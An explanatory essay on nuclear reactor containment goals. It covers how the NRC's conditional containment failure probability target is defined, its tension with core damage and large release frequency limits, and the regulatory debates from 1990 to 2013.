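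Leaving out such accidents, in which both safeguards fail together, makes the containment look better. One argument for doing so is that perhaps no affordable containment would survive the earthquake, so including it would obscure how well the containment performs in accidents that designers can do something about. Another is that estimates for very rare sequences are weak, but that weakness was one of Taylor's main reasons for wanting a reliable containment.

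The NRC's current review plan applies the goal to all the sequences together, which makes a cutoff as high as Combustion Engineering's hard to justify. PRA software still discards the rarest combinations of failures to keep the calculation manageable, but it normally sets the cutoff at a much lower frequency.

### Leakage, dose or size of release

The NRC's staff defined failure by leakage, not dose. Under Taylor's 1992 definition, a containment has failed if it is no longer intact and leaks uncontrollably, at a rate "substantially greater" than its design basis leakage. Designers allow for this small leakage because no containment is perfectly tight. It is typically between about 0.1 and 1 percent of the contained gas per day.

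The definition does not put a number on "substantially". NRC's simplified LERF method uses a threshold of about 100 percent of the containment's volume per day, because earlier studies found that leaks above that rate matter for early deaths. For Mark III containments, the threshold is about 1,000 percent, because the release would first pass through a pool that would trap at least 90 percent of the radioactive particles. A leak of 20 percent a day would be at least twenty times the design leakage at most plants, so an analyst could reasonably call it a failure, even though it would be too small to count under NRC's method.

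A definition based on dose, such as Combustion Engineering's, measures harm more directly. Suppose the broken pipe in the two-sequence reactor is deep under water, and the water traps enough radioactive material to keep the dose beyond half a mile below 25 rem. Under the leakage definition, the bypass is still a containment failure, and the CCFP is 0.07. Under the dose definition, the bypass counts only as core damage, so if the other failures all produce doses above 25 rem, the CCFP is 0.18 divided by 9.5, or about 0.02.

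Under the dose definition, designers get credit for anything that reduces the release, even if the building has failed. This is sensible if the purpose is to protect people nearby, but less so if the purpose is a second barrier whose strength doesn't depend on detailed predictions. The dose also depends on the weather and on where the analyst measures it.

The choice of dose also affects what counts as failure. In EPRI's *Technical Aspects of Advanced Light Water Reactor Emergency Planning* (1993), the utilities' criterion for passive reactors was a dose of no more than 1 rem at half a mile over about the first 24 hours. A release that produced 10 rem there on the first day would fail EPRI's test but pass Combustion Engineering's. EPRI calculated the dose for median weather, so the real dose would be higher in about half of all weather conditions. It also required designers to preclude accidents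 that could bypass the containment, rather than relying on the dose criterion alone.

A limit on the size of the release, like the 100 terabecquerels of cesium-137 in Finland and Canada, does not depend on the weather. The NRC might have adopted a similar limit. In March 1991 the commissioners told their staff that the definition of containment failure would depend partly on how a large release was defined. Taylor replied a year later that he did not expect this to affect the staff's approach, and restated the leakage definition for all the evolutionary designs. The staff never settled on a definition of a large release, so a release size never replaced the leakage definition.

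### The ABWR's vent

GE's results for the ABWR are the clearest example of why the word "uncontrollable" matters. GE calculated a CCFP of about 0.5 without a hardened vent (a relief line built to withstand high pressure) and about 0.06 with one. According to Taylor, GE and the NRC's staff had agreed to use the leakage definition, though the staff had not finished reviewing the analysis.

*PRA as a Design Tool*, a chapter of the ABWR's design control document, describes the vent line, which runs from the wetwell, the space above the containment's water pool, to the plant's stack. A metal disk blocks the line. If the pressure rises beyond what the designers planned for normal accidents, the disk bursts before the pressure reaches the Service Level C limit. The gas has to pass through the pool to reach the line, and the water traps much of the radioactive material. None of this needs electric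 power or an operator. Once the pressure has fallen and normal cooling is working again, operators can close two valves to seal the containment.

Radioactive material still leaves the plant through the vent, but this is a planned route that operators can later close, so the release is not uncontrollable leakage and the accident does not count as a containment failure. Judging by GE's two figures, the vent changes the outcome from failure to success in roughly 44 of every 100 core damage accidents. If the agreed definition had counted every vented release as a failure, the CCFP would have remained near 0.5 or higher.

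The vent also brings a physical improvement. Without it, the ABWR's containment was most likely to break under high pressure at the drywell head, the steel cover above the reactor. Radioactive material could then have escaped without passing through the pool, and nobody could have closed the hole. The vent makes the release smaller, although water does little to hold back noble gases such as xenon. Whether the vented accidents would count as failures under a dose definition would depend on how much material the pool trapped.

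NRC's simplified method also distinguishes vents by their route. At a Mark I plant, gas vented from the wetwell has passed through the pool, so analysts consider the release too small to cause early deaths. Gas vented from the drywell bypasses the pool, so early venting from there can count toward LERF.

The ABWR needed the vent's eightfold improvement in CCFP to meet the containment goal. The vent had almost no effect on CDF, and GE found that the design would meet the NRC's health objectives for the public by a wide margin with or without it.

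The low figure also relies on equipment that does not have to meet every standard for safety systems. When NRC staff reviewed the ABWR's certification renewal, they described the vent as part of a system that is not safety-related, although the design relies on it in severe accidents. This matches Taylor's 1990 position that equipment used only in severe accidents need not have the usual backups or quality assurance, as long as there was reasonable assurance that it would work. The vent's simplicity makes this easier to accept than it would be for a pump, and its designers built it to withstand earthquakes.

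### How long the containment must hold

The staff's 1990 wording of the CCFP goal covered the period from the onset of core damage to a loss of containment integrity, but did not specify a time after which failures no longer counted. The deterministic alternative used 24 hours. The cutoff can determine whether a plant passes, because a damaged core continues to produce heat for much longer than a day.

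Suppose the 2 percent for the pump failure covers only the first 24 hours, and rising pressure breaks the containment in another 10 percent of cases over the next two days. The CCFP would then be 0.07 at 24 hours and 0.17 at 72 hours, so whether the reactor passes depends on the time window. With no time limit, the result would depend largely on repairs, since a containment with no way to remove heat will eventually fail.

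The main argument for a short window is that a late failure gives people time to leave. Short-lived radioactive material also decays in the meantime, and some of the rest settles inside the containment. But a late release can still be large. Cesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so hardly any of it decays in a day. A 24-hour CCFP is therefore a better guide to the risk of early deaths than to the risk of contaminating land for decades.

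Even for early deaths, using a short window means assuming that people can evacuate. An earthquake or a severe storm might block the roads and disable the warning systems. For accidents that begin this way, analysts using NRC's simplified method also count late failures.

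## Why set two targets instead of one limit on large releases?

A regulator could set only a limit on large releases and leave designers to decide how to meet it. Large releases are what harm the public, so anyone who wants separate targets for core damage and containment has to explain what they add. The usual argument has four steps:

1. A PRA misses some causes of core damage.
2. The missed causes may be more frequent than all the modeled ones together, especially in a design with a very low calculated CDF.
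3. In at least some of the accidents that the PRA missed, the containment would still hold.
4. A regulator should therefore insist on a good containment even where the calculated release frequency is already low enough.

### Proportional errors and missing causes

CDF estimates can be badly wrong, but that alone does not favor Design A. Suppose analysts have underestimated both designs' CDFs by a factor of 100. A's true CDF is then 1 in 100 per year and B's is 1 in 10,000. Multiplying by their CCFPs of 0.01 and 1 gives both designs the same LRF, 1 in 10,000 per year. The error raises both LRFs by the same factor, regardless of how each design balances prevention and mitigation.

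Causes missing from the model work differently because they add to the CDF. If nobody noticed that a burst pipe could flood the room with all the emergency pumps, the flood will happen as often as the pipe bursts, however small the rest of the CDF is. Overlooked accidents raise B's LRF far more than A's, and the difference grows with the frequency of those accidents. If unmodeled causes add 1 in 10,000 per year to either design's CDF, and A's containment works as well in these accidents as in the modeled ones, A's LRF rises to 2 in a million and B's to 101 in a million. The added frequency is pessimistic, since it is about twice the mean CDF for operating US plants.

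### Claims too small to check

Design B depends on the claim that its core will suffer damage only once in a million years. Confirming this from operating records with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 million reactor-years without core damage, and the world's power reactors have run for only about 20,000 in total. The claim therefore rests on a model of how rarely several safety systems would fail together.

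In 1991 Youngblood, Pratt and Hardin of Brookhaven National Laboratory doubted claims that a single active system, meaning one that needs power or moving parts to work, would fail only about once in a million demands. Suppose a system has three identical pumps, any one of which can cool the core, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three pumps fail together once in a million attempts. But if 1 percent of the failures have a cause that affects all three pumps, such as a wrong setting, the system fails about once in 10,000 attempts. An analyst could easily overlook this shared cause and estimate a failure rate a hundred times too low.

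Some causes are hard to model. In *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions*, Nourbakhsh gives the example of how well a plant's operating organization performs, which PRAs cannot explicitly include. Poor management could plausibly affect maintenance, training and emergency procedures all at once.

With two targets, a designer can show a large release frequency of 1 in a million per year by showing a CDF of 1 in 100,000 per year and a CCFP of 0.1, without claiming that any one part of the plant is that reliable. The ACRS had reasoned similarly in 1980. But multiplying the two figures gives the right answer only if the containment is as reliable in accidents that nobody modeled as in those that analysts studied.

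### Causes that defeat both layers

So far, the comparison has assumed that the unmodeled causes leave A's containment intact. If one in ten of them also defeated it, A's LRF would be about 12 in a million per year instead of 2. If half of them did, A's LRF would be about 50 in a million, and A would lose most of its advantage, since B's LRF would be only twice as high. Making A's containment ten times more reliable in the other accidents would then hardly help, because nearly all the large releases would come from causes that defeat it.

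The case for two targets therefore depends on how independent the two layers are. The NRC glossary entry *Defense in depth* calls for "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense". In practice, the systems that protect the core and the containment share a site, a staff and often a power supply. The International Atomic Energy Agency lists human failure, internal and external hazards, and containment bypass as potential common failures of several levels of defense. An external hazard such as a flood can disable the cooling of both the core and the containment, as the tsunami did at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

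A numerical target can give designers a reason to make the layers independent, although it can't guarantee that they will be. If a PRA models a shared power failure, that failure raises the CCFP, and the designer can lower the CCFP again by giving the containment its own power supply or a way to shed heat without power. Designers lose this incentive if analysts may leave such accidents out. Combustion Engineering's proposal to exclude the rarer earthquakes that defeat both layers would have removed it for those earthquakes. A target can't account for shared causes that nobody has thought of. The best protection against those is probably to make the two layers physically different, for example by using passive features in the containment where pumps protect the core.

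### When the containment estimate is wrong

Analysts can be as wrong about the containment as about the core, and then Design A performs worse than calculated. The table adds a Design C, with the CDF and CCFP that the NRC's staff favored for new plants in 1990, and shows the effects of two possible errors. In one, unmodeled causes add 1 in 10,000 per year to the CDF without affecting the containment. In the other, the true CCFP is 0.1 higher than calculated, except in Design B, where it is already 1.

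| | Design A | Design C | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDF, per reactor per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| CCFP | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Large releases per million reactor-years, as calculated | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With the error in CDF | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| With the error in CCFP | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| With both errors | 22 | 22 | 101 |

Design B is the best of the three if only the containment estimate is wrong, but by far the worst if the PRA omits causes of core damage. If both errors occur, A and C tie, and a design about halfway between them would do slightly better, with about 17 large releases.

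This supports limits on both CDF and CCFP, but it doesn't justify 0.1 or any other particular value. The best split between the two depends on how large an error the regulator expects in each estimate, and the most important errors are those nobody has been able to estimate.

### Structuralists and rationalists

Engineers also disagree about whether a second layer is necessary in itself or only as a remedy for uncertainty. ACRS's *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), a letter to the NRC's chairman, came with a paper by Sorensen, Apostolakis, Kress and Powers that called the first position "structuralist" and the second "rationalist".

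A structuralist asks of each safeguard, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?" The plant must be prepared for that failure, however unlikely, so it needs a containment and an emergency plan even if a PRA suggests that they will never be used. Design B fails this test because it has no effective barrier left once the core is damaged, while Design A still has one and passes.

A rationalist begins with numerical limits on risk, calculates whether the plant meets them, and adds safeguards where the calculation is too uncertain. Both designs meet a release limit of 1 in a million per year, so the rationalist would ask how far to trust B's CDF and A's CCFP. If B's CDF were too uncertain, a stronger containment would be one remedy, and better prevention might be another. If B's designers could remove the uncertainty, the rationalist would have no further objection. The ACRS accepted that,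 on this view, a plant could conceivably meet its release limit without any containment.

The structuralist can always ask what happens if the next barrier fails too. The committee wrote its letter partly because of "seemingly arbitrary appeals to defense in depth", which it thought had delayed changes such as new leakage limits for steam generator tubes. Asking the question also may not reveal every weakness. According to Sorensen and colleagues, engineers didn't identify some significant accidents until they developed PRA, including the bypass in which reactor coolant breaks into a low-pressure system. The rationalist, by contrast, has to measure uncertainty that comes partly from what the PRA leaves out.

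The committee tried to say how much containment is enough, using a plant with a CDF of 1 in 10,000 per year and a CCFP of 0.5. Judging by the NRC's 1990 study of five plants, such a containment would generally be good enough to meet the health objective for prompt deaths. The committee treated a LERF of 1 in 100,000 per year as a substitute for that objective. (CDF times CCFP is five times higher than this, so at most about one in five of the containment failures could lead to a large early release.)

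The committee said that whether 0.5 was enough depended on the uncertainty in the LERF estimate. The NRC would set a limit on that uncertainty as a matter of policy, and a plant that exceeded it would need a better containment or a lower LERF. The required CCFP would then differ between designs. This follows the argument more closely than a fixed CCFP of one in ten does, but the committee conceded that setting the uncertainty limit would take considerable judgment, especially for uncertainties outside the PRA.

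*Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Callan, 1998) reproduces a letter describing a real case of this kind that the ACRS faced in 1997. The NRC's staff wanted Westinghouse to add water sprays to the AP600's containment. They argued that nobody knew exactly how fast radioactive particles would settle out of the air on their own, and that sprays would help balance prevention and mitigation. Westinghouse replied that the design already met the safety goals. The committee agreed with the staff that a mitigation system was appropriate, but would have preferred to see the uncertainties and the sprays' drawbacks assessed first. It asked the NRC for a policy statement on how much defense in depth the commissioners expected.

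Sorensen and colleagues proposed a compromise. Regulators would take the structuralist view at the top level and set separate goals for measures such as CDF and CCFP. For individual systems and components, they would take the rationalist view and add safeguards only to deal with uncertainty. Sorensen's group considered this practical for the time being, and expected the rationalist view to provide the stronger foundation once PRAs covered most of what mattered.

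The NRC still uses both structuralist and rationalist language. Its glossary says that a plant should not rely on any single layer alone, "no matter how robust", which is a structuralist position. Section 53.250 of the federal regulations, which CustomsMobile's *Defense in depth* reproduced in 2026, requires defense in depth "to compensate for uncertainties in the analysis", which is close to the rationalist definition.

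### The proposal to make core damage frequency a safety goal

A limit on large releases alone lets a designer neglect either the core or the containment if the other is good enough. The ACRS addressed neglect of the core in August 1996. It calculated that the NRC's health objectives alone could allow a CDF above 1 in 1,000 per year, which for 100 reactors would mean a core damage accident about every ten years. The committee therefore wanted to make the existing benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a fundamental safety goal alongside the health objectives. In April 1997 it described this change as a defense-in-depth principle that would balance prevention and mitigation.

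Shirley Ann Jackson, the NRC's chairman, asked the staff for their views and pointed out that several operating plants did not meet the figure by their own estimates. A CDF goal was also hard to justify by its benefit to society, whereas the health objectives followed directly from such considerations.

Callan (1997), in *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective to a Fundamental Commission Safety Goal*, gave arguments for and against the change. A core damage frequency (CDF) goal would make it clear that the NRC wanted to prevent even core damage that did the public no serious harm. People might understand it more easily than a health objective, and analysts could estimate CDF without predicting how a molten core behaves. But the goal would be stricter than the health objectives, so some plants the NRC considered safe enough would no longer qualify. Callan also warned that a CDF goal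 without a containment goal would favor prevention too much, since a plant could meet it and the health objectives with a poor containment. The staff were already using the CDF benchmark in their decisions, so making it a fundamental goal would change little in practice. Callan recommended postponing the question.

Few participants at the staff's November 1999 workshop wanted to revise the policy. According to *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2000), industry representatives thought that promoting the benchmark would in effect create a much more conservative safety goal. A representative of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, feared that the NRC would use revised goals to relax its regulations. Travers proposed keeping the number as a subsidiary objective but making the prevention of severe core damage a qualitative goal. He also proposed replacing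 the old large release guideline with a LERF objective of 1 in 100,000 per year, partly to establish the need for balance between prevention and mitigation.

In June 2000 the commissioners accepted the two numerical objectives but rejected the goal in words by three votes to two. The NRC's record of the vote, also titled *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2000), gives their reasons. Commissioner Merrifield agreed that balance was important but thought the existing goals were an adequate basis for it. Chairman Meserve voted for the goal in words, although he worried that people would see it as a shift from protecting public health to protecting property. He opposed making the CDF number a fundamental goal because analysts could manipulate CDF estimates "by subtle changes in assumptions". He thought that if people treated the number as a limit, they might be tempted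 to adjust their models until a plant complied. This objection applies at least as strongly to a CCFP target, because the choice of cutoff alone can move CCFP from one side of 0.1 to the other.

The commissioners voted four to one against issuing even this reduced revision, according to NRC's *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001). In *Staff Requirements*, Vietti-Cook (2001) told the staff that the commissioners wanted a more significant revision later. The 1986 statement therefore kept its large release guideline, nearly eight years after the staff had given up trying to define a large release.

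Design B would have met both of the revision's numerical objectives. Its CDF is a hundred times lower than the CDF objective, and its LERF is at least ten times lower than the LERF objective, even if all its large releases are early. For a plant with a CDF of 1 in 10,000 per year, a LERF limit of 1 in 100,000 per year means that at most one in ten core damage accidents may lead to a large early release. If the plant's CDF is 1 in 100,000 per year or less, the same limit allows every core damage accident to lead to one. Separate limits on CDF and LERF therefore prevent a designer from neglecting the prevention of core damage, but a designer with a very low CDF could still neglect the containment unless there is also a limit on CCFP or a judgment about balance.

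### Balance without a number

The NRC chose to rely on judgment for changes to existing plants. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, first published in 1998, explains how owners can use a PRA to support a request to change their plant's licensing basis. The guide uses CDF and LERF to judge the risk, but it also requires the change to be consistent with defense in depth. According to Sorensen and colleagues, one example it gives of this consistency is a balance among preventing core damage, preventing containment failure and mitigating the consequences. This is usually shortened to a "reasonable balance", and the test for it has no numerical threshold.

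The balance test matters most when an owner combines several changes. Suppose a plant has a CDF of 2 in 100,000 per year and a CCFP of 0.1. The owner installs another diesel generator, which halves the CDF, and asks in return to retire a containment cooling system, which doubles the CCFP to 0.2. If every containment failure leads to a large early release, the LERF is 2 in a million per year before and after, so the NRC has no risk-based reason to refuse. In 1996 the ACRS thought the NRC should judge such packages by their overall effect on risk but still maintain defense in depth. Under the balance test, a reviewer could refuse to let the owner retire the cooling system.

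Another reviewer might approve the same package, because the test doesn't specify how much balance is reasonable. An owner can't predict what will pass, and the test leaves room for the arbitrary appeals that the ACRS complained about. But the owner also can't pass just by adjusting the assumptions until the CCFP falls below 0.1. A reviewer who uses judgment can also consider why the CCFP has risen. Retiring the cooling system weakens the containment, whereas a new generator can raise the calculated CCFP without weakening the containment.

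## Can a reactor become safer and still fail the test?

A new generator can raise a plant's CCFP because it prevents core damage accidents that the containment would mostly have survived. If the effect is large enough, a reactor that passed the one-in-ten test can fail it after the improvement.

In the earlier example of a reactor with two accident sequences, pump failures damage the core 9 times in a million years and a bypass does so 0.5 times, which gives a CCFP of 0.07. Suppose the designer installs better pumps, which cut core damage from pump failures to 0.9 times in a million years, and changes nothing else. A later design change then introduces new accidents that damage the core 10 times in a million years and break the containment in 2 percent of cases. The table counts every containment failure as a large release.

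| Events per million years | Original | Better pumps | Better pumps and new accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage from pump failure | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Core damage from bypass | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Core damage from new accidents | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total core damage | 9.5 | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| Large releases | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| CCFP | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.06 |

The better pumps reduce core damage by about 85 percent and large releases by about 24 percent, yet the reactor now fails the test by a wide margin. The version with the new accidents passes, even though it has more core damage and more large releases than either earlier version.

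This happens because CCFP is an average over core damage accidents, and an average rises when its below-average members become rarer. The containment fails in only 2 percent of pump failures, which is below the original average of 7 percent. For a small change in the frequency f of any one sequence, the effect is:

change in CCFP = (p − CCFP) / CDF × change in f

Here p is the probability that the containment fails in that sequence. If p is smaller than the CCFP, making the sequence rarer raises the CCFP. Any ratio of this form can rise in this way, and the effect is stronger in reactors whose cores are already well protected, because the CDF in the denominator is small. LRF changes by p times the change in f, so it cannot rise when an accident becomes less frequent.

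To pass with the better pumps, the designer would have to cut the bypass frequency from 0.5 to 0.08 events per million years. The original reactor would have passed with a frequency as high as 0.8 per million years. Making pump failures ten times rarer therefore cuts the permitted bypass frequency by the same factor.

The last column would also apply if analysts discovered that they had overlooked accidents with a frequency of 10 in a million years. The plant would be less safe than they had thought, yet its calculated CCFP would fall from 0.37 to 0.06. Such discoveries are plausible. In the transcript of NRC's *561st Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2009), George Apostolakis recalled a 1978 conference at which almost every paper that analyzed a safety system put its failure probability at about 1 in a million. He said nobody would report such a figure today, and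 he expected the very low estimates for new reactors to rise in the same way once people had built and run them.

### EPRI's objection

EPRI recognized the problem before the NRC adopted the guideline. Taylor reported in January 1990 that the utilities' steering committee believed a containment criterion could "inhibit innovative improvements in core protection features" and distort the balance of a design. The arithmetic supports this concern, since installing better pumps can make a design that meets the guideline fail it.

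One reply is that the NRC would not apply the guideline so mechanically. Taylor wrote that the staff did not intend to use it in a way that might detract from overall safety, and the commissioners attached a similar condition that June. In 2009 Donald Dube of the NRC's Office of New Reactors told the ACRS that the staff would not get too concerned about small departures from 0.1. This flexibility helps a designer with a CCFP of 0.12, but probably not one with 0.37. Vendors also have to make their main design decisions trusting the judgment of reviewers who may not see the design until years later.

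A better reply is that a high CCFP accurately describes the accidents that remain. With the better pumps, more than a third of the reactor's core damage accidents bypass the containment, and the NRC wanted designers to make a special effort against this kind of accident. But bypasses are just as frequent in the original reactor, where a CCFP of 0.07 would have given nobody a reason to look for them. If 0.5 bypasses per million years is too many, it was too many before the designer improved the pumps. A high CCFP is therefore a good reason to examine the remaining accidents in the PRA, but it does not on its own justify rejecting the design.

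### What new designs report

Vendors have greatly improved prevention without reaching a CCFP of 0.37. The new designs Dube discussed, including Westinghouse's passive AP1000 and GE's passive ESBWR, had calculated CDFs roughly ten to a thousand times lower than those of operating plants. According to the NRC transcript, he put typical CCFPs for new designs at a couple of percent, with a few at around 10 percent.

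These figures weaken EPRI's objection but don't refute it. The vendors knew the target and designed for it, and a list of finished designs leaves out any improvements they dropped because the changes would have raised the CCFP.

The target clearly helped in the ABWR's case. Taylor gave the reactor's core damage frequency as about 6 in a million per year, so GE's CCFP of 0.5 without the vent implies about 3 containment failures per million years. With the vent, the CCFP falls to 0.06 and the failures to about 0.4 per million years. However, a limit of one large release per million years would also have required the vent if every containment failure counted as a large release.

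Dube thought it would be hard to push CCFP much lower, because new designs use some of the same equipment for prevention and mitigation. A single tank may supply water to both the core and the containment. If losing that tank causes 2 percent of all core damage and always leads to containment failure, the CCFP can't fall below 0.02, however strong the walls are. If the designer then halves the core damage from all other causes, the tank's share nearly doubles, and so does the minimum CCFP.

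The reported LRF and CCFP figures also leave out earthquakes, which can defeat both layers at once. Biff Bradley of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, told the committee that vendors left them out because they assessed earthquakes by a separate method that produces no frequency. He added that owners would have to quantify the risks from earthquakes and fires before loading fuel, so the published values describe only a plant's design.

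Differences in scope can also distort the ratio. GE Vernova's UK safety report for the BWRX-300, a small boiling-water reactor, covers core damage from internal faults in all modes of operation, but presents a Level 2 analysis only for full power. Dividing the release frequency by the total core damage frequency would count shutdown accidents in the denominator but not in the numerator, making the CCFP look too low.

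### Targets that do not multiply

The NRC reviews new reactors against a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, a conditional containment failure probability of 0.1 and a large release frequency of 1 in a million per year. The product of the first two is 1 in 100,000 per year, ten times the guideline for large releases. In 2009 Apostolakis asked whether a design could meet the other goals and still violate the one for large releases, and Dube said it could.

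The staff's CDF target of 1 in 100,000 would have fitted, but the commissioners kept 1 in 10,000. Dube thought this mattered little in practice, since EPRI's requirements document specifies 1 in 100,000 and all the vendors had adopted that goal or a stricter one.

The three targets agree only at a CDF of 1 in 100,000 per year, which is EPRI's goal. Below that, a CCFP limit of 0.1 is stricter than the large-release guideline. At a CDF of 1 in a million per year, it allows one large release in 10 million years, a tenth of what the guideline allows. At 1 in 10 million, it allows a hundredth. The commissioners warned in 1990 against accidentally creating a new release guideline, but the CCFP limit does this for reactors with the lowest CDFs.

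### How can a subset have the looser limit?

At the same meeting, Apostolakis also asked how the limit on LERF could be ten times looser than the guideline for LRF, when large early releases ought to be a subset of large releases. The NRC's LERF limit for operating reactors is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the LRF guideline is 1 in a million.

Doug True of ERIN Engineering, who appeared with NEI, answered that it depended on what "large" meant. He had helped write the 1995 EPRI guide that first proposed LERF. He and his co-writers wanted a measure that analysts could calculate without predicting effects off site, and they set its limit by working backward from the NRC's health objective for prompt deaths. EPRI's *Insights on Risk Margins at Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) gives figures from a later NRC check of the same kind. The objective is equivalent to a risk of 5 in 10 million per year for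 someone living within a mile of the plant. After a severe release from the Surry plant, that person's average chance of an early death would be about 0.03. Multiplying by a LERF of 1 in 100,000 per year gives 3 in 10 million per year, which is within the objective.

In its 1990 study of five plants, the NRC counted a release toward the large release frequency (LRF) only if it caused at least one early death. True used the same study to add up all the releases that met the definition of LERF, meaning they were early and had not passed through sprays or a water pool. LERF was more than ten times higher than LRF. At the Zion plant in Illinois, 8.5 percent of the large early releases would have caused an early death, compared with 0.04 percent at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. John Stetkar, another member of the committee, concluded that the study's LRF was actually a frequency of fatal accidents,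 since it depended on the weather and on whether people had taken shelter.

Apostolakis said it was "absolutely terrible" that a room of experts had needed 40 minutes to understand this. They still hadn't settled the matter. William Shack pointed out that nobody knew what the commissioners had meant by a large release in 1986, and the staff said that five designs under review used roughly five definitions. Some applicants defined it by the dose about half a mile away, and others by the fraction of the core's iodine and cesium released. One had at some point counted any release above the containment's design leakage. The staff had accepted the definitions because almost all of them were conservative.

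True's explanation also changes the previous calculation. A plant with a CDF of 1 in 10,000 per year and a CCFP of 0.1 has a containment failure once in 100,000 years. Even if every failure caused a large early release, and 8.5 percent of those releases killed someone promptly, as at Zion, a fatal release would occur less than once in a million years. The targets for core damage and containment would therefore be compatible with the release guideline if a release counts as large only when it kills someone promptly. But the CCFP target would be stricter still for a reactor with a CDF of 1 in a million per year, which would have a fatal release less than once in 100 million years.

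More recent research suggests that early deaths would be even rarer. According to EPRI, an NRC study of severe accidents found that the most serious release at one plant would give a nearby resident about a 1.5 in a million risk of early death, rather than 0.03. If that plant had such a release once in 100,000 years, the risk would be less than 1/20,000 of the health objective. EPRI concluded that LERF may not be a very meaningful measure for decisions, though it still thought that containments should hold, for defense in depth.

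The low figure depends on people evacuating before a large release reaches them, and it comes from particular accidents at particular plants. Still, if the figure is roughly right, early deaths can't justify a strict target for containment. The case for a strict target has to rest on doubts about the PRA, or on harms that the health objectives don't measure, such as contaminated land.

### The debate over new reactors, 2009 to 2013

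The committee was discussing these definitions because the NRC had to decide how to regulate new reactors once they were running. CCFP measures containment performance relative to the reactor's own CDF. The NRC could similarly judge changes and failures at a new plant relative to that plant's own low risk, or it could use the same fixed limits as for older plants.

Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, an owner can ask for a change that raises CDF by up to 1 in 100,000 per year. An AP1000 had a calculated CDF of a few in 10 million per year, so its owner could propose a change that multiplied the CDF several times and still be far within the limit. Inspections raised the same difficulty, because the NRC grades findings partly by how much a problem has increased CDF. Dube warned that at some new plants major systems could be out of service for long periods without the finding rising from green, the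 least serious grade, to white, the next one up.

The staff's white paper of February 2009, with one later addition, set out six options:

- keep the existing limits for all reactors;
- judge changes relative to each plant's baseline risk, at old and new plants alike;
- lower the limits for new reactors by a factor of ten or more;
- combine relative and fixed limits;
- keep the existing limits but add one on LRF for new reactors;
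- decide case by case.

Under the relative option, the staff might allow an increase of, say, 10 percent. A plant with a CDF of 1 in a million could add 1 in 10 million, while a plant with a CDF ten times lower could add only 1 in 100 million. This resembles the CCFP problem because the safer plant gets the tighter limit. Michael Corradini and Shack suggested taking a percentage of the NRC's target instead, so that the allowance wouldn't depend on an uncertain estimate for each plant.

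NEI wanted to keep the existing limits. Bradley said that most of the changes the NRC had approved were at least ten times smaller than the guide permitted, and that average CDFs had fallen since the early 1990s. ACRS member Said Abdel-Khalik replied that CDFs might have fallen faster without the changes. Bradley also argued that estimates around 1 in 10 million were too uncertain to base decisions on, and that the public would struggle to understand why two reactors on one site faced different enforcement. Corradini thought the public might find it odder if a new technology only had to be as safe as one 60 years old. Apostolakis thought the answer depended on what the safety goals were for. If they expressed the risk the public would accept from any reactor, then a new one that met them was safe enough.

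The commissioners sided largely with the industry. NRC's *Background and History*, a chronology of the debate, records that on 2 March 2011 they found the existing goals and measures sufficient for new plants. They also said that new reactors with larger safety margins "should have greater operational flexibility than current reactors". On this view, the owner of a reactor with a low CDF should have more freedom, whereas the CCFP guideline tightens the limit on releases as CDF falls.

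They told the staff to test the decision on realistic cases. The staff took serious findings from operating plants and worked out how the NRC would have graded them if they had occurred at new designs. The NRC's 2013 staff paper *Recommendations for Risk-Informing the Reactor Oversight Process for New Reactors* reports that the existing limits were acceptable, but that a problem would probably have to disable several systems through a common cause, or last a long time, to be rated worse than green. The calculations also failed to produce an appropriate response when a barrier such as the reactor's coolant boundary deteriorated.

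In June 2012 the staff therefore proposed "deterministic backstops", rules that would trigger a response whatever the PRA showed. These might cover weakened barriers, long equipment outages or repeated failures. The ACRS had recommended that the staff consider relative limits for inspection findings. That October the commissioners rejected the backstops as proposed and asked the staff to reconsider relative measures and provide a history of LRF. NRC's *Evaluate and Develop Risk-Informed Regulatory Guidance for New Reactors* (2013) notes that the resulting paper gave arguments for and against requiring LRF at all operating reactors, possibly alongside LERF.

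When the staff applied relative limits to the same cases, the findings became more serious. When they added estimated earthquake risk to the baseline, some became less serious again, because the same equipment failure was now a smaller share of the plant's overall risk. The staff also tried limits that dropped in steps as the baseline CDF fell, but an owner just below a step could then gain by calculating a slightly higher CDF. A hybrid used fixed limits above a CDF of 1 in a million and relative limits below it. Industry representatives generally preferred this to the other relative approaches. Some of them expected new plants to be above that threshold once earthquake risk was included, in which case the hybrid would change nothing.

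The NRC staff rejected all three and returned to the backstops, which they now called "qualitative measures". Reviewers would rate factors such as defense in depth, safety margins and how long a problem had lasted, then use a table to combine the rating with the calculated risk. Industry representatives worried that this would count some factors twice and could only raise a finding's significance. The staff answered that they would leave out anything the PRA already covered, and that a good rating could also lower the significance. They asked the commissioners for permission to develop the idea.

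The debate was about operating plants, and it left the one-in-ten guideline for new designs unchanged.

### Would another test work better?

One alternative is to drop the ratio and cap CDF and LRF separately. In the table, the caps are 10 core damage events and 1 large release per million years. Another is to keep the CCFP test but waive it once LRF is low enough, set here at 0.1 large releases per million years. The table shows both alternatives for the three versions of the two-sequence reactor and for Design B, whose containment never prevents a large release.

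| | CCFP of at most 0.1 | Caps on CDF and LRF | CCFP test that lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Better pumps | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Better pumps and new accidents | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Design B | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Separate caps solve the paradox because making an accident rarer can't raise either frequency, so an improvement in prevention can never turn a pass into a fail. But Design B passes the caps, as it would have passed the limits on CDF and LERF that the NRC considered in 2000.

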